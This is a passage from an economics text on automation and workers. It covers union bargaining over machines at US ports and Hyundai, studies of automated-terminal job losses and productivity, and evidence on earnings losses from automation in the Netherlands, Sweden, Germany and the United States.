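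### When a halfway design leads somewhere

Group drive was a halfway design that led to further changes. It paid for itself, and owners learned from it that they could gather related machines into separate workshops. Some engineers were still defending it in 1926, but owners who wanted to go further could do so once they had the money, without asking anyone's permission.

Waymo's test cars in Minneapolis have people behind the wheel, a halfway design the company dropped in other cities when it judged the cars ready. A person in the front seat is useful while the car is new to the streets and makes mistakes often enough for someone to catch them. But if the law requires someone in that seat however good the car gets, it blocks the move to driverless cars, and the loss is greatest when the wage is most of what the machine could save.

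A council that wants monitors for safety could therefore write the conditions for removing them into the rule. It might require one in each car until the company has driven, say, five million miles in the city with fewer reportable crashes than human drivers would have. At 4 such crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about 20 over that distance, enough to show a large difference but not a small one. A company might accept losses for a year or two if it knew the requirement would end. If the council wants to protect drivers' incomes, no safety record would satisfy it, and it would do better to negotiate over money.

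The 1962 commission on firemen wrote this kind of conditional rule when it recommended that no yard engine run without a fireman unless it had a working dead-man control, a device that stops the engine if the driver lets go. The device dealt with the danger of a driver collapsing with nobody else in the cab. California's freeway order is also conditional, since it lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Minneapolis could set a test with road works and police stops and let companies pass it with either better software or a person in the front seat.

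## What happens when unions bargain over machines? The docks and the car plants

Before shipping containers, dockers moved cargo by hand, and on the American West Coast their union had won rules that made the job slower than necessary. A sling could carry no more than 2,100 pounds. If goods arrived on a pallet, dockers took them off, put them on the dock and stacked them again. Half the men in a ship's hold might rest while the other half worked. The employers bought out these featherbedding rules in 1960.

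### The West Coast sells its work rules

The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960 let employers use machines and smaller gangs in return for about $5 million a year. Part of the money guaranteed fully registered dockers a weekly wage if work ran short. The rest gave older dockers a lump sum or an early pension when they left. Harry Bridges, who led the union, reasoned that the machines were coming anyway and that his members should get paid for accepting them while they could still delay them.

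Cargo grew so fast in the 1960s that the wage guarantee cost almost nothing, and members later shared out the unspent money. The guarantee did not cover junior dockers, known as class B men. Containers then cut the work of loading a ship far more than either side had foreseen. In 1971 the union began a 134-day strike, which won it a standing pay guarantee.

The union went further in 2008 and agreed to allow "fully mechanized and robotic-operated marine terminals", Nacht and Henry write in *Terminal Automation in Southern California*. In exchange, its members got more maintenance and repair work, training and a guarantee of 40 hours' pay a week, according to the Pacific Maritime Association, the employers' group. Eligible members who can't find full-time work, whether because of automation or not, can draw that pay until retirement.

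The current contract, which runs to 2028, adds limits on automation, according to UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork* (2024), a review that California's legislature ordered. Automated terminals must keep minimum crews, including new "automation clerks" who deal with containers the machines can't handle. Employers may not automate fitting and removing the locks that hold stacked containers together, and remote crane operators must work on the dock. An employer that automates and violates the union's rights in the process must stop automating until it has fixed the violation.

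Pickers in the earlier parcel-depot example had good reason to doubt a promise of lifelong payments, because their union would disappear along with their jobs. The dockers' union can enforce its guarantee much more easily. One contract covers all 29 West Coast ports and more than 20,000 workers, so if a terminal operator automates and then breaks its promise, the union can still stop ships from San Diego to the Canadian border. Union members also still work inside the automated terminals, doing repairs.

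### The East Coast keeps the machines out

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockers on the East and Gulf Coasts, also gave up work rules in the 1960s. It let New York employers cut the gang from 20 men to 17 in return for a guaranteed 1,600 hours' pay a year. The union took a harder line in 2024. Its members struck for three days in October, their first coastwide strike since 1977, and won a 62 percent pay rise over six years, or about 8.4 percent a year. The two sides did not agree on automation until the following January, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*.

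Under the new contract, employers can't install equipment that is "devoid of human interaction". The union and the employers must agree on any other new technology, and if they can't, an arbitrator decides. Members ratified the deal on 25 February 2025 and it runs to 30 September 2030, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology* (2025). The union's president, Harold Daggett, claimed "full protections against automation". But the employers gained more freedom to bring in technology that doesn't eliminate jobs, and the union made concessions on absenteeism.

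The contract also allows semi-automated cranes, but employers must add one job for each, including those they already have. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, big stacking cranes travel part of the way by themselves, then a worker watching a video feed lifts and places the container. One worker can look after several of these cranes at once, while each conventional crane would need at least one driver.

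In New Jersey the extra workers will maintain the equipment, not drive it. Their jobs are make-work unless the cranes need that much maintenance, in which case the rule costs the employer little and mainly settles who does the work. Either way, Labor Notes expects the cranes to use less labour than conventional ones and ports to keep buying them. The Port of Virginia intends to add 36 to the 116 it has. By the end of the contract the top hourly rate will be about $63, so 36 extra workers would cost the port around $4.5 million a year in wages. That is a nuisance for a large port, but it doesn't wipe out the saving the way a monitor in every robotaxi would.

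The difference between the two contracts only partly explains where the machines are. Seattle, Tacoma and Oakland have had the same right to automate as Los Angeles since 2008, but the UCLA Labor Center found no automated terminals in any of them. One terminal in New Jersey and two in Virginia have automated stacking cranes, even though their union is more hostile to automation. Cargo volume probably matters at least as much as the contract. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, cites one person in the industry who estimated that an automated terminal needs at least 2.5 to 3 million TEU a year to earn back its investment. A TEU is the volume of a twenty-foot container, so the common forty-foot box counts as two. Most American ports handle less than that estimate.

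Driverless vehicles, however, are found only on the West Coast. They are what the ILA most wants to avoid, and Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Labor Requirement in Conventional versus Fully Automated Terminals* shows why. A conventional gang of 15 at one ship's crane has eight truck drivers, four people directing traffic under the crane, two crane operators and a signalman. Driverless vehicles can do the work of the eight drivers, more than half the gang.

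### Did automation add or remove jobs in Los Angeles and Long Beach?

Two studies published in 2022, as the West Coast contract was about to expire, drew opposite conclusions from the same two terminals. TraPac in Los Angeles began automating in 2014, and Long Beach Container Terminal finished the main part of its project in 2016.

Nacht and Henry, whose study the employers paid for, compared dockers' paid hours in 2015 and 2021. Hours rose by 31.5 percent at the two automated terminals and by 13.9 percent at the others. They concluded that automation had raised the demand for dockers.

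The union paid for the other study, *Someone Else's Ocean* (Flaming and Burns, 2022), which estimated that automation had eliminated 572 full-time jobs a year at the two terminals in 2020 and 2021. The UCLA Labor Center gives a range of 572 to 627 jobs, or 4.4 to 4.8 percent of about 13,000 dockers. According to the Center, Flaming and Burns measured the hours of dock work per container and compared hours worked on board ships with hours worked on land. Ship work is harder to automate, so when land hours fall relative to ship hours, machines are the likely cause.

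The two findings are much closer than they look. Nacht and Henry also report that the number of containers at the automated terminals more than doubled. If each container had needed as much labour as before, hours would have at least doubled too, but they rose by only 31.5 percent. The difference is at least 68.5 percent of the terminals' 2015 hours.

That can be turned into jobs, roughly. Dockers at the two ports work about 19.5 million hours in a typical year, and the two terminals handled 9 percent of the containers before they automated. If they also used 9 percent of the hours, that was about 1.75 million. Then

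0.685 × 1.75 million ≈ 1.2 million hours,

which is about 600 full-time jobs. The 9 percent is a guess as far as hours go, and total hours were probably somewhat lower in 2015, which would bring the figure nearer 500. But the employers' own numbers imply about the same loss as the union's.

The studies disagree because they compare the terminals with different things. Nacht and Henry compare them with their own past, while Flaming and Burns compare them with how much work the same containers would have provided without the machines. The UCLA Labor Center reports that the two terminals' share of the ports' containers rose from 9 to 18 percent, mostly because cargo moved there from conventional terminals. A container that moves to an automated terminal adds less work there than it removes from the conventional one.

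The union's figure is too high if the cargo would have gone to another port without automation, because the work would not have been there to lose. Nacht and Henry argue that losing cargo to other ports is the real danger. They put throughput at the automated terminals at 510 TEU per acre, against about 350 at the conventional ones, and the two ports have almost no room to expand. In 2021, when as many as 100 ships were waiting offshore, the extra capacity may well have brought in cargo that would have gone elsewhere. That is less plausible in an ordinary year. Terminal size also makes both studies harder to interpret, because a busier terminal needs fewer gate clerks and supervisors per container, whether or not it has robots.

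Some other claims in the employers' study are weaker than they sound. Nacht and Henry write that the automated terminals processed containers up to twice as fast, but their chart shows containers per hour of dockers' labour, which doesn't tell us whether ships could leave sooner. They also note that the dockers' workforce grew by 11.2 percent in Los Angeles and Long Beach and by 8.4 percent at other West Coast ports. Container volume at the two ports rose by more than 30 percent over the same years, which would explain the difference without automation. However, their count of hours leaves out mechanics, whose work the robots presumably increased, so the true loss of work may be a bit smaller than both studies imply.

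Flaming and Burns also projected much larger losses if machines took over 50 or 75 percent of dock-work hours. According to the UCLA Labor Center, they estimated that dockers would lose $402 million to $628 million a year in wages, and that the resulting drop in their spending would eliminate 2,445 to 3,818 other jobs. A separate simulation by the Los Angeles County Economic Development Corporation forecast 3,480 to 6,450 fewer jobs after ten years, even though it assumed that automation would make the ports 10 percent more productive. In Sydney, where there was no boom to hide the effect, a terminal at Port Botany cut its workforce from 436 to 213 within two years of bringing in automated vehicles.

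### Are the machines any faster?

Automated terminals often aren't faster than conventional ones. The credit-rating company Moody's found that they made 25 to 30 crane moves an hour, against 30 to 40 at conventional terminals, according to the UCLA Labor Center. Flaming and Burns cite a productivity gap of 7 to 15 percent. The GAO didn't find enough published studies or data to settle the matter, so it interviewed 34 port authorities, terminal operators, unions and others. Two operators said that after several years their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment, which they hadn't expected. Others said that automation let them stack containers closer together and handle more of them.

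Most people GAO asked about faster gates and tracking software thought these had helped. The doubts are about the big machines, which have trouble in fog and rain and with anything unusual.

There was more agreement about safety. One operator told GAO that its terminal used to have two or three injuries a month and that there had been none in the months since it installed automated cranes, though this is one terminal over a short period. Auckland's experience was much worse. Its port, which had been the most productive in Oceania, slowed down after it began automating in 2016, and managers pushed workers to make up the difference. Three dockers died in the first four years, and the port gave up the project in 2022. The UCLA Labor Center puts the cost to the port and the wider economy at $1.2 billion.

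Newer evidence is broadly similar. In *The Impact of Automation on the Efficiency of Port Container Terminals*, Tsagkaris and Moschovou (2025) compared 20 ports in and around the Mediterranean. They measured how much cargo each port handled for its land and equipment, then tested whether the more automated ports did better. They found that automation alone did not necessarily raise efficiency, while the number of containers per ship mattered a good deal. With only 20 ports, they could easily have missed a moderate effect of automation.

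Operators are more positive about automation. PortEconomics' *Container terminal automation assessment of drivers and benefits* summarises a 2023 survey in which most of the benefits that operators had expected did appear. These operators chose to automate, so they have some reason to think well of it. Rodrigue, Notteboom and Pallis, two of whom were among the survey's three researchers, note in a textbook that the industry's hopes of cutting operating costs by 25 to 50 percent and raising productivity by up to 30 percent remain unfulfilled. Individual operators may have hoped for less.

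Terminal operators spend hundreds of millions on slower machines partly to save on wages and land, and partly because machines don't strike. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Container Terminal Automation* lists the near-elimination of labour disruptions among the benefits that early adopters underestimated. A participant in the UCLA Labor Center's interviews thought automation was "more about control than about any kind of efficiency". An industry source in The Loadstar's *The paradoxes of port productivity* disagrees that the motive is cost or control, and says terminal managers automate because they doubt they will find enough dockers in 20 years' time.

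### What follows if they are no faster

A machine that works no faster than a person can still pay for itself by replacing wages, and dockers' wages are high. Flaming and Burns put the average at $62.44 an hour in 2021. The UCLA Labor Center reports that dockers earn 83 percent more than other workers who live near the ports, and that a premium remains after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and education. If a docker could earn $34 an hour elsewhere, about $28 of the hourly wage is rent, meaning pay above what the worker could earn in the next-best job.

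Suppose a machine costs $50 for each hour of dock work it replaces. The firm saves $12 and the docker loses $28, so society is $16 poorer and the firm's saving is too small to compensate the docker. A wider gap between the wage and what the worker could earn elsewhere leaves more room for machines that benefit the firm but make society poorer. Economists use the term **so-so automation** for machines that displace people while adding almost nothing to output.

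TraPac and Long Beach Container Terminal took about $2.1 billion of investment between them, much of it from the public port authorities. At 2,000 hours a year each, 572 jobs cost about $71 million a year in wages, so saving those wages would take 29 years to cover the investment, before interest. If benefits double the cost of a docker, it would take about 15 years. A few ports and operators told GAO that automated equipment takes 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself, by which time it is wearing out. The 29- and 15-year figures are too high, because some of the $2.1 billion went on infrastructure that the ports would have needed anyway. Still, they suggest that the project pays for itself only if the terminal fills its extra capacity as well as replacing dockers.

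Whether automation benefits society therefore depends on the value of the land. At a port with room to expand, slow robots mostly move money from dockers to shipping companies. But if a port has no spare land, fitting 40 percent more containers on each acre could save the cost of building a new terminal, which would benefit society even if each crane were slower.

### Hyundai's robots

Hyundai Motor owns Boston Dynamics, which makes a humanoid robot called Atlas. It plans to put the robots to work at its plant in Georgia, in the United States, from 2028, and then gradually at other plants. In January 2026 its South Korean union declared that not one robot would enter the plants without an agreement.

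By June the union was ready to threaten a strike to get job guarantees, Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*. Members authorized a strike by a 92 percent vote, though the vote was only partly about robots, since pay, bonuses and the retirement age were also in dispute. Partial strikes began in July, and in August the union held its first full-day strike in ten years. By the end each worker had struck for 60 hours. Industry sources estimated the lost production at 55,200 vehicles, worth more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion), according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026).

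Hyundai Motor and its union reached a deal on 25 August, and six days later 61.55 percent of the 31,166 members who voted approved it, according to 헤럴드경제's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026). The union estimated that the higher pay, bonuses and shares were worth about 40 million won (roughly $29,000) per member. The company also dropped ten legal actions for damages and asset seizures against the union. If the law changes, workers will be able to stay in their jobs until 65 instead of 60.

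The deal gave the union much less on robots. Hyundai promised to share information about new projects openly and to work with the union on its response to changes in the industry. It will also hire 500 technical workers for its Korean lines, 200 in late 2027 and 300 in 2028. The hiring was meant to ease fears about jobs, according to *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026). But that is about one hire for every 80 union members, and the workforce will still shrink if more than 500 retire. The union accepted that robotics was essential to the company's survival.

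The members got a lot of money but no reported veto. They gave up nothing permanently, because the union bargains with Hyundai again within a year or two, before Atlas is due in any Korean plant. Unlike the port employers, who can't move a Los Angeles terminal somewhere else, Hyundai can try its robots first in a plant that opened without a union, then bargain in Korea with a working example.

### What American car workers asked for

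When the United Auto Workers (UAW), the American car workers' union, struck at Ford, General Motors and Stellantis in 2023, it made the more ambitious demand of a 32-hour week for 40 hours' pay. The idea was that workers should take their share of higher productivity as free time, and that shorter weeks would spread the remaining work over more people. The union also asked the companies to keep paying workers at closed plants to do community work.

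The companies refused a 32-hour week at 40 hours' pay, which would have raised the cost of an hour's work by a quarter (40 ÷ 32 = 1.25). They agreed to raise basic pay by 25 percent by 2028 and gave the union the right to strike over plant closures. That right gives the union leverage when a company most wants to cut jobs, roughly as the dockers' power does at the ports.

The union had tried both kinds of bargain before. From 1948 its contract with General Motors raised wages by a set amount each year for rising productivity, on the understanding that workers would accept better machines. That worked well as long as the company grew. In 1984 the union won a "jobs bank", which paid workers displaced by new technology nearly their full wages even when they had nothing to do. The jobs bank became very expensive as the carmakers shrank, and the union gave it up in 2009, when General Motors and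 Chrysler needed a government rescue. The dockers had much the same guarantee, but theirs depended on a whole coast's trade rather than on companies that were going bankrupt.

### Terms that share the gains and terms that delay

ILA members have received a **container royalty** since 1960, when containers began to cut their work. Shippers pay it on each ton of cargo, so it grows with what the machines move, and nobody has to predict how many jobs will be lost. Employers later kept half of the money above a certain tonnage. The new contract ends that, and Labor Notes estimates that dockers at busy ports could each gain tens of thousands of dollars a year. The ILA takes 10 percent of royalties in dues and only 0.9 percent of ordinary pay, so it has less reason to fear cranes than if its dues came only from wages. The flaw is that the royalty goes only to people still working on the docks.

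| Contract term | Who benefits | Effect on the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement money, 1960 | Older dockers who leave | Lets them in |
| West Coast pay guarantee | Registered dockers, until retirement | Lets them in |
| Container royalty | Dockers who remain | Lets them in |
| One job per semi-automated crane | One extra worker per crane | Lets them in at a higher cost |
| Bar on fully automated equipment | Present dockers | Keeps them out until 2030 |
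| Hyundai's 500 hires | New recruits | Leaves the matter open |

The West Coast terms come closest to the deal in which the winners pay the losers. They cost employers little in good years, because a docker whose terminal automates can usually get a shift at another one, and employers pay out only if work disappears. But the terms protect only union members. More than 10,000 people at Los Angeles and Long Beach are "casuals", who pick up shifts when there is extra work, have no vote in union matters and may wait years to log enough hours to join. When automation removes 600 jobs' worth of hours, the registered dockers stay and the casuals wait longer, just as the 1960 guarantee left out the class B men.

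The ILA's ban on full automation postpones it, giving today's dockers a few more years of work. They get no share of the machines' savings, because without the machines there are none. An employer also wouldn't start a project that takes 10 to 20 years to pay off when the next contract might forbid it. The country loses little by waiting if automated terminals are no faster than conventional ones. If they improve, the union could give up the ban in 2030 in exchange for a guarantee like the West Coast's, and could ask for it to cover casual workers too.

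## What happens to workers whose jobs are automated?

Economists' estimates of what automation costs workers, based on tax and census records, range from almost nothing to more than a year's pay, largely because the studies follow different people. A study of every employee at a firm that automates will find a small average loss because most of them stay, while a study of people who lost their jobs will find a large one. West Coast dockers have a contract that pays them if machines take their work, but most workers have no such protection.

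### Employees of firms that automate

The most direct evidence comes from the Netherlands, where firms' accounts include a line for spending on outside automation services, such as self-service tills, warehouse systems and automated customer service. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) linked this spending to each employee's earnings from 2000 to 2016.

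The economists compared firms that automated with firms that would automate later. Comparing firms that automated with ones that never do would mislead, because firms that automate tend to be growing faster anyway. Bessen and colleagues' 2020 draft explains this method, a kind of **event study**, most fully.

1. They looked for a year in which a firm's automation spending, as a share of its costs, jumped to at least three times its usual level. About 29 percent of firms had one.
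2. They took the employees who had been at the firm for at least three years before the jump.
3. They matched these people with similar earners in the same industry whose own firm would not have its jump for at least another five years.
4. They compared how the earnings of the two groups changed from the year before the jump.

Suppose two employees each earn €40,000 in 2004. One works for a firm that automates in 2005, the other for a firm that automates in 2012. If the first earns €41,000 in 2009 and the second €42,200, automation has cost the first €1,200, or 3 percent of former pay. This comparison is valid only if the two would otherwise have done equally well. The study's data support that assumption, because the two groups' earnings had moved together in the years before the automation. The results hardly changed when the economists dropped firms that had merged or restructured. The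 losses were somewhat smaller without firms that had probably changed their managers, so new management may explain a little of the loss.

In the draft, the average loss is 1 percent of former annual pay in the year of the jump and rises steadily to 3 percent four years later, for a total of 10 percent of one year's pay, or about €4,000. The total in the published version is 9 percent. Unemployment and other benefits replaced only about 15 percent of what people lost. Losses were larger for older workers, people with a mid-level education and workers at small firms, which probably have fewer other jobs to move people into. Employees with less than three years at the firm lost nothing on average, and neither did people whose firms had bought a lot of computers.

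Bessen and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to days without work, since they found no clear fall in daily pay. But the average employee in the draft spent only about 13 extra days out of work over the five years, less than 4 percent of a year. Cuts in daily pay that were too small for the study to measure reliably probably account for part of the loss too.

The loss averaged 9 percent of a year's pay over five years, but few workers would have lost exactly that amount. In the fifth year, 12.5 percent of employees at automating firms left, compared with 8.8 percent in the comparison group. If that gap had widened evenly over the five years, roughly one in ten employees at the automating firms would have left because of the automation. If those workers bore the whole loss, each lost about 90 percent of a year's pay over the five years.

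The Dutch event study also leaves out workers at rival firms. In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) studied Dutch industrial firms that imported robots between 2009 and 2020. Firms that adopted robots produced about 15 percent more than similar firms and employed about 4 percent more people, while their competitors cut jobs. Some people therefore lose work because a rival of their employer adopted robots.

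At firms with robots, wages were about 5.4 percent lower for workers whose tasks robots could do, such as routine manual work, and about 3.4 percent higher for everyone else. Part of that gap exists because these firms already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots couldn't do. When Acemoglu and colleagues compared each person's pay with the same person's earlier pay, the loss shrank to 1 percent and the gain to 1.5 percent. These smaller figures better estimate how robots affect a given worker's hourly pay, but they leave out pay that people lose while out of work, and workers with replaceable tasks were also less likely to stay employed.

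### When a whole occupation goes

Workers who leave one automated firm can look for the same job at another, but American telephone operators couldn't because one company, AT&T, ran most of the network. Between 1920 and 1940, it installed dial equipment, which let callers connect their own calls, in exchanges serving more than half of the country. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) found that when a city switched to dial, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. The job had employed about 2 percent of young, white, American-born working women, and a larger share of the teenagers among them.

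AT&T's regional companies switched similar cities to dial service at very different times, so researchers can compare operators whose exchanges were automated with operators whose exchanges weren't. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939. Most women changed their names when they married, which made them hard to trace, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to find the same women in the next census, ten years later. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhood.

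Telephone operators in cities that had switched to dial service were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later. Those who had been over 25 at the start were about 7 points less likely to be working at all, a large effect at a time when many women stopped working when they married. Among operators who still had a job, about one in ten had moved to a lower-paid occupation because of the change. This last estimate uses each occupation's typical pay in 1940, so it would miss a woman who kept the same kind of job for less money.

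The US Women's Bureau surveyed 78 displaced operators in two of these cities for a 1933 report. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had found work elsewhere, in shops, offices and factories. Many had been unemployed in between and then earned less. The other 27, more than a third of those surveyed, had neither kind of job.

Girls who reached working age after the switch did much better. Their employment rate didn't fall, because more of them became typists and secretaries, and more worked in restaurants, which often paid less. Much of the extra secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before, an example of the new-task effect. But in manufacturing cities, and in places that the Depression had hit hard, other work for young women didn't grow enough to make up for the lost operator jobs. An operator of 35 with fifteen years'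 experience has more to lose than a young person, who can fairly easily choose another occupation when employers nearby are hiring.

Most occupations shrink more slowly than this. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) compared Swedes who in 1985 worked in occupations that later shrank sharply, usually because of technology, with people of the same sex, age, education and income in other occupations. The study used American handbooks to identify the declining occupations, counting those that had lost at least a quarter of their jobs.

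Between 1986 and 2013, people in shrinking occupations earned 2 to 5 percent less in total than similar people in other occupations, a loss of seven to seventeen months' average pay. Those who had been in the lowest-paid third of their occupation lost 8 to 11 percent, or two to three years' pay. Edin and colleagues think these figures probably overstate the loss, because the comparison group may have gained from the same technology.

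The Swedish and Dutch results are closer than they look. The Dutch loss of 9 percent of one year's pay, spread over five years, is 1.8 percent of what the employees would have earned in that time, near the bottom of the Swedish range. But it was still growing when the study period ended, so the full loss may well be higher.

Swedish workers mostly coped by changing occupation, which the lowest earners found hardest. Sweden spends heavily on retraining, which may have helped. Edin and colleagues found similarly modest average losses in the United States, which spends much less on retraining, although the US estimates are less precise.

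### Why mass layoffs cost so much more

The economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan showed in 1993 that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their firms were in trouble earned about 25 percent a year less than they otherwise would have, even several years later. In 2011 Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated that American men who were laid off in a mass layoff lost earnings over the next 20 years equal to 1.4 years of their former pay if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent.

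These losses are more than fifteen times the Dutch loss of 9 percent of a year's pay. But studies of mass layoffs count only people who lost their jobs, while the Dutch figure averages them with colleagues who kept theirs. If one employee in ten bore the whole Dutch loss, each of them lost 0.9 years' pay over five years, which is much closer to the 1.4 years' pay that American men lost over twenty.

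The rest of the gap probably comes from how people lose their jobs. Economists usually define a mass layoff as a firm cutting at least 30 percent of its staff at once. Hundreds of people with the same skills then look for work in the same town, often during a recession, while their old employer is shrinking. A firm that automates is usually growing, and it can let its workforce adjust through retirements and resignations and move some displaced workers into other jobs. In the Netherlands, workers who lose their jobs in mass layoffs go on to earn lower wages, but Bessen and colleagues found little sign of this after automation.

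The depot picker whose pay falls from 20 an hour to 15 loses 25 percent. That matches the loss of a long-serving worker laid off by a struggling firm, and is far more than most employees of an automating firm lose. If the depot kept most of its pickers in other jobs, the average loss would be much closer to 1 an hour than 5, and the firm could cover it far more easily.

### Why American and German towns fared differently

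Employee records don't show what happens to people a firm never hires or to nearby businesses such as cafés, so economists also compare employment across places. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the United States between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points. If about 60 percent of adults work, there are about 1,670 adults for every thousand workers, so the estimate amounts to about three jobs lost per robot.

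The same method gives a different result in Germany, which had many more robots per worker than the United States. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, studied German counties from 1994 to 2014 and found no fall in total employment. Factories in counties with more robots employed fewer people, but new jobs in services, especially services to other businesses, made up for the loss. Their earlier presentation of the research, *Adjusting to Robots* (2018), put the loss at two manufacturing jobs per robot. *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (2022) reports that economists found no loss of total employment in Japan either.

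As German manufacturers adopted robots, they cut jobs mostly by hiring fewer young people. Workers already in the factories became more likely to stay with their plant. About three quarters of this increase came from people who moved to a different occupation in the same plant, usually one that was better paid and less routine. Young people who would once have gone into a factory went into services, and more of them went to university instead of taking an apprenticeship. Manufacturing workers who had to leave their plant lost a good deal and did not easily recover.

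Trade unions may explain part of the difference between the two countries. German firms with a works council, an elected body of employees, have to consult it on many decisions, and it can bargain to prevent layoffs. Dauth and colleagues grouped German regions by whether union membership was high or low in 1993. Where it was high, robots raised workers' chance of staying at the same plant twice as much as where it was low, and the loss of manufacturing jobs was about a third as large. Strongly unionised regions may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that unions were the cause.

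The German result is also uncertain. Dauth and colleagues report two measures of error, and by the more cautious one, neither the loss of factory jobs nor the gain in service jobs is clearly different from zero. Their figures are consistent with either a modest overall loss of jobs in Germany or a gain.

Timing may also explain part of the difference. Altindag, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, applied much the same method to the United States from 2004 to 2016. Robots were associated with lower local employment in the early years, as Acemoglu and Restrepo had found, but had almost no effect around 2010 and were associated with higher employment after that. Over the whole period, robots did not lower the share of people in work.

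This estimate does not prove that robots have become harmless. It depends heavily on what happened in car-making towns, because car manufacturers installed 81 percent of the new robots in America in those years. General Motors and Chrysler went bankrupt in 2009 and the industry then recovered, which could account for some of the later rise in employment.

### When a town recovers but its workers don't

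A town's employment rate can recover even if the people who lost their jobs never find good ones. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) tested this by following both towns and individuals from 2000 to 2019 in American census and payroll records. It studied competition from Chinese imports, but the same question applies to automation.

The towns that imports had hit hardest recovered after 2010, gaining more jobs in services than they had lost in factories. According to NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition*, total employment had grown by about 2 percentage points by 2019 in places with substantially more import competition than average (one standard deviation).

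Few of the new jobs went to former factory workers. Most went to people who had been too young to work in 2000 and to immigrants taking their first American job. These workers were more likely than the old factory workforce to be female or Hispanic, or to have a college degree. Many of the jobs were in health care, schools, shops and restaurants, which pay less than average for comparable workers.

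People who worked in manufacturing in 2000 were about 1 percentage point less likely to have a job by 2010 for each such step up in competition. Most of that gap had closed by 2019, but more of them were working in lower-paying industries. The lowest-paid third fared worst. They were less likely to have a job and much less likely to have risen into a well-paid one. The best-paid third had nearly caught up.

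Factory workers in towns like these became less likely to take a job elsewhere, although economists had expected people to leave. Autor and colleagues suggest that the workers stayed and grew old there. Cheaper housing gave them a reason to stay, and once they retired, federal pensions and health insurance paid for many of the new jobs in local clinics. Displaced telephone operators, by contrast, had been somewhat more likely to move away.

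Chinese imports probably hurt workers more than robots do, because a factory that loses its customers to a foreign rival shrinks or closes, while one that buys robots tends to grow. But when telephone exchanges were automated, the older operators were worse off, while later generations found work. In Germany, by contrast, established workers mostly kept their places and newcomers had to start their careers elsewhere. A town's employment rate alone can't distinguish these outcomes.

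The council in the depot town would therefore have to find out what the pickers themselves were earning ten years after the machines arrived, because good overall figures would not show that the pickers had fared well.

### Disability benefits, drivers and carers

Older workers who lose physically demanding jobs often end up on disability benefits, which in the United States usually means leaving work for good. Robots could make this more common by replacing workers, or less common by doing the lifting that injures them. Altindag and colleagues found in confidential federal records that one more robot per thousand workers was associated with about 8 fewer disability applications a year per 100,000 working-age people, a drop of about three quarters of a percent. The drop was steepest among people aged 55 to 64, whose employment also rose the most.

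Across the places studied, that comes to about 35,000 fewer applications a year. Each year's fall would eventually save the government an estimated $3.4 billion, with a margin of error from $1.1 billion to $5.7 billion. The estimate assumes that the people who didn't apply would have won benefits about as often as those who applied because of the recession after 2007.

Altindag and colleagues acknowledge that some displaced workers go on to disability benefits, citing a 2026 study by Di Giacomo and Lerch. Workers who keep an easier job may still outnumber those who lose a hard one. The health effects also vary between countries. Altindag and colleagues cite another study, which found that manufacturing workers in Norway took more sick leave after robots arrived, mainly for muscle and joint problems.

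There is less evidence on the jobs that machines are taking over now. Bessen and colleagues' figures include shops with self-service tills and firms with automated warehouses, but Dutch records don't list people's occupations, so there is no separate figure for cashiers or warehouse pickers. Robotaxis still have too small a share of ride-hailing to have done most drivers much harm.

When the losses do come, they may take the form of lower earnings rather than dismissals, because ride-hailing drivers in the United States are normally independent contractors. If Waymo takes a fifth of the trips in a city, each driver waits longer between fares, and some quit. Thousands of drivers would each earn slightly less per hour, and most couldn't claim ordinary unemployment benefits for it. These losses wouldn't show up in a study like the Dutch one, because the drivers don't work for the company that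 automates. But a driver who started last year and could leave next week has less to lose than a career telephone operator.

Employers can also adopt machines without displacing anyone, as some have in care work. Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka reported in 2021 that Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots employed more carers and nurses, mostly on flexible contracts, and found it easier to keep staff. Regular nurses earned somewhat less, perhaps because the work had become lighter. Japan has a shortage of carers and subsidises the robots, so results might differ in a country with plenty of carers.

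### The estimates side by side

The first seven rows come from studies of automation or of declining occupations and places, and the last is the benchmark from mass layoffs.

| Study | Setting | Who lost | How much | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bessen and colleagues | Dutch firms that automated, 2000–2016 | Long-serving employees, especially older ones and those at small firms | 9% of one year's pay on average | Five years, and still growing in the fifth |
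| Acemoglu and colleagues | Dutch industrial firms with robots, 2009–2020 | Workers whose tasks robots could do | 1% of hourly pay, comparing each person with their own past | Average over the years after the robots arrived |
| Feigenbaum and Gross | US telephone operators, 1920–1940 | Existing operators, mainly those over 25 | 7 points less likely to be working | Ten years on |
| Edin and colleagues | Shrinking occupations in Sweden, 1986–2013 | People already in them, especially the lowest paid | 2–5% of earnings, or 8–11% for the lowest-paid third | Total over 28 years |
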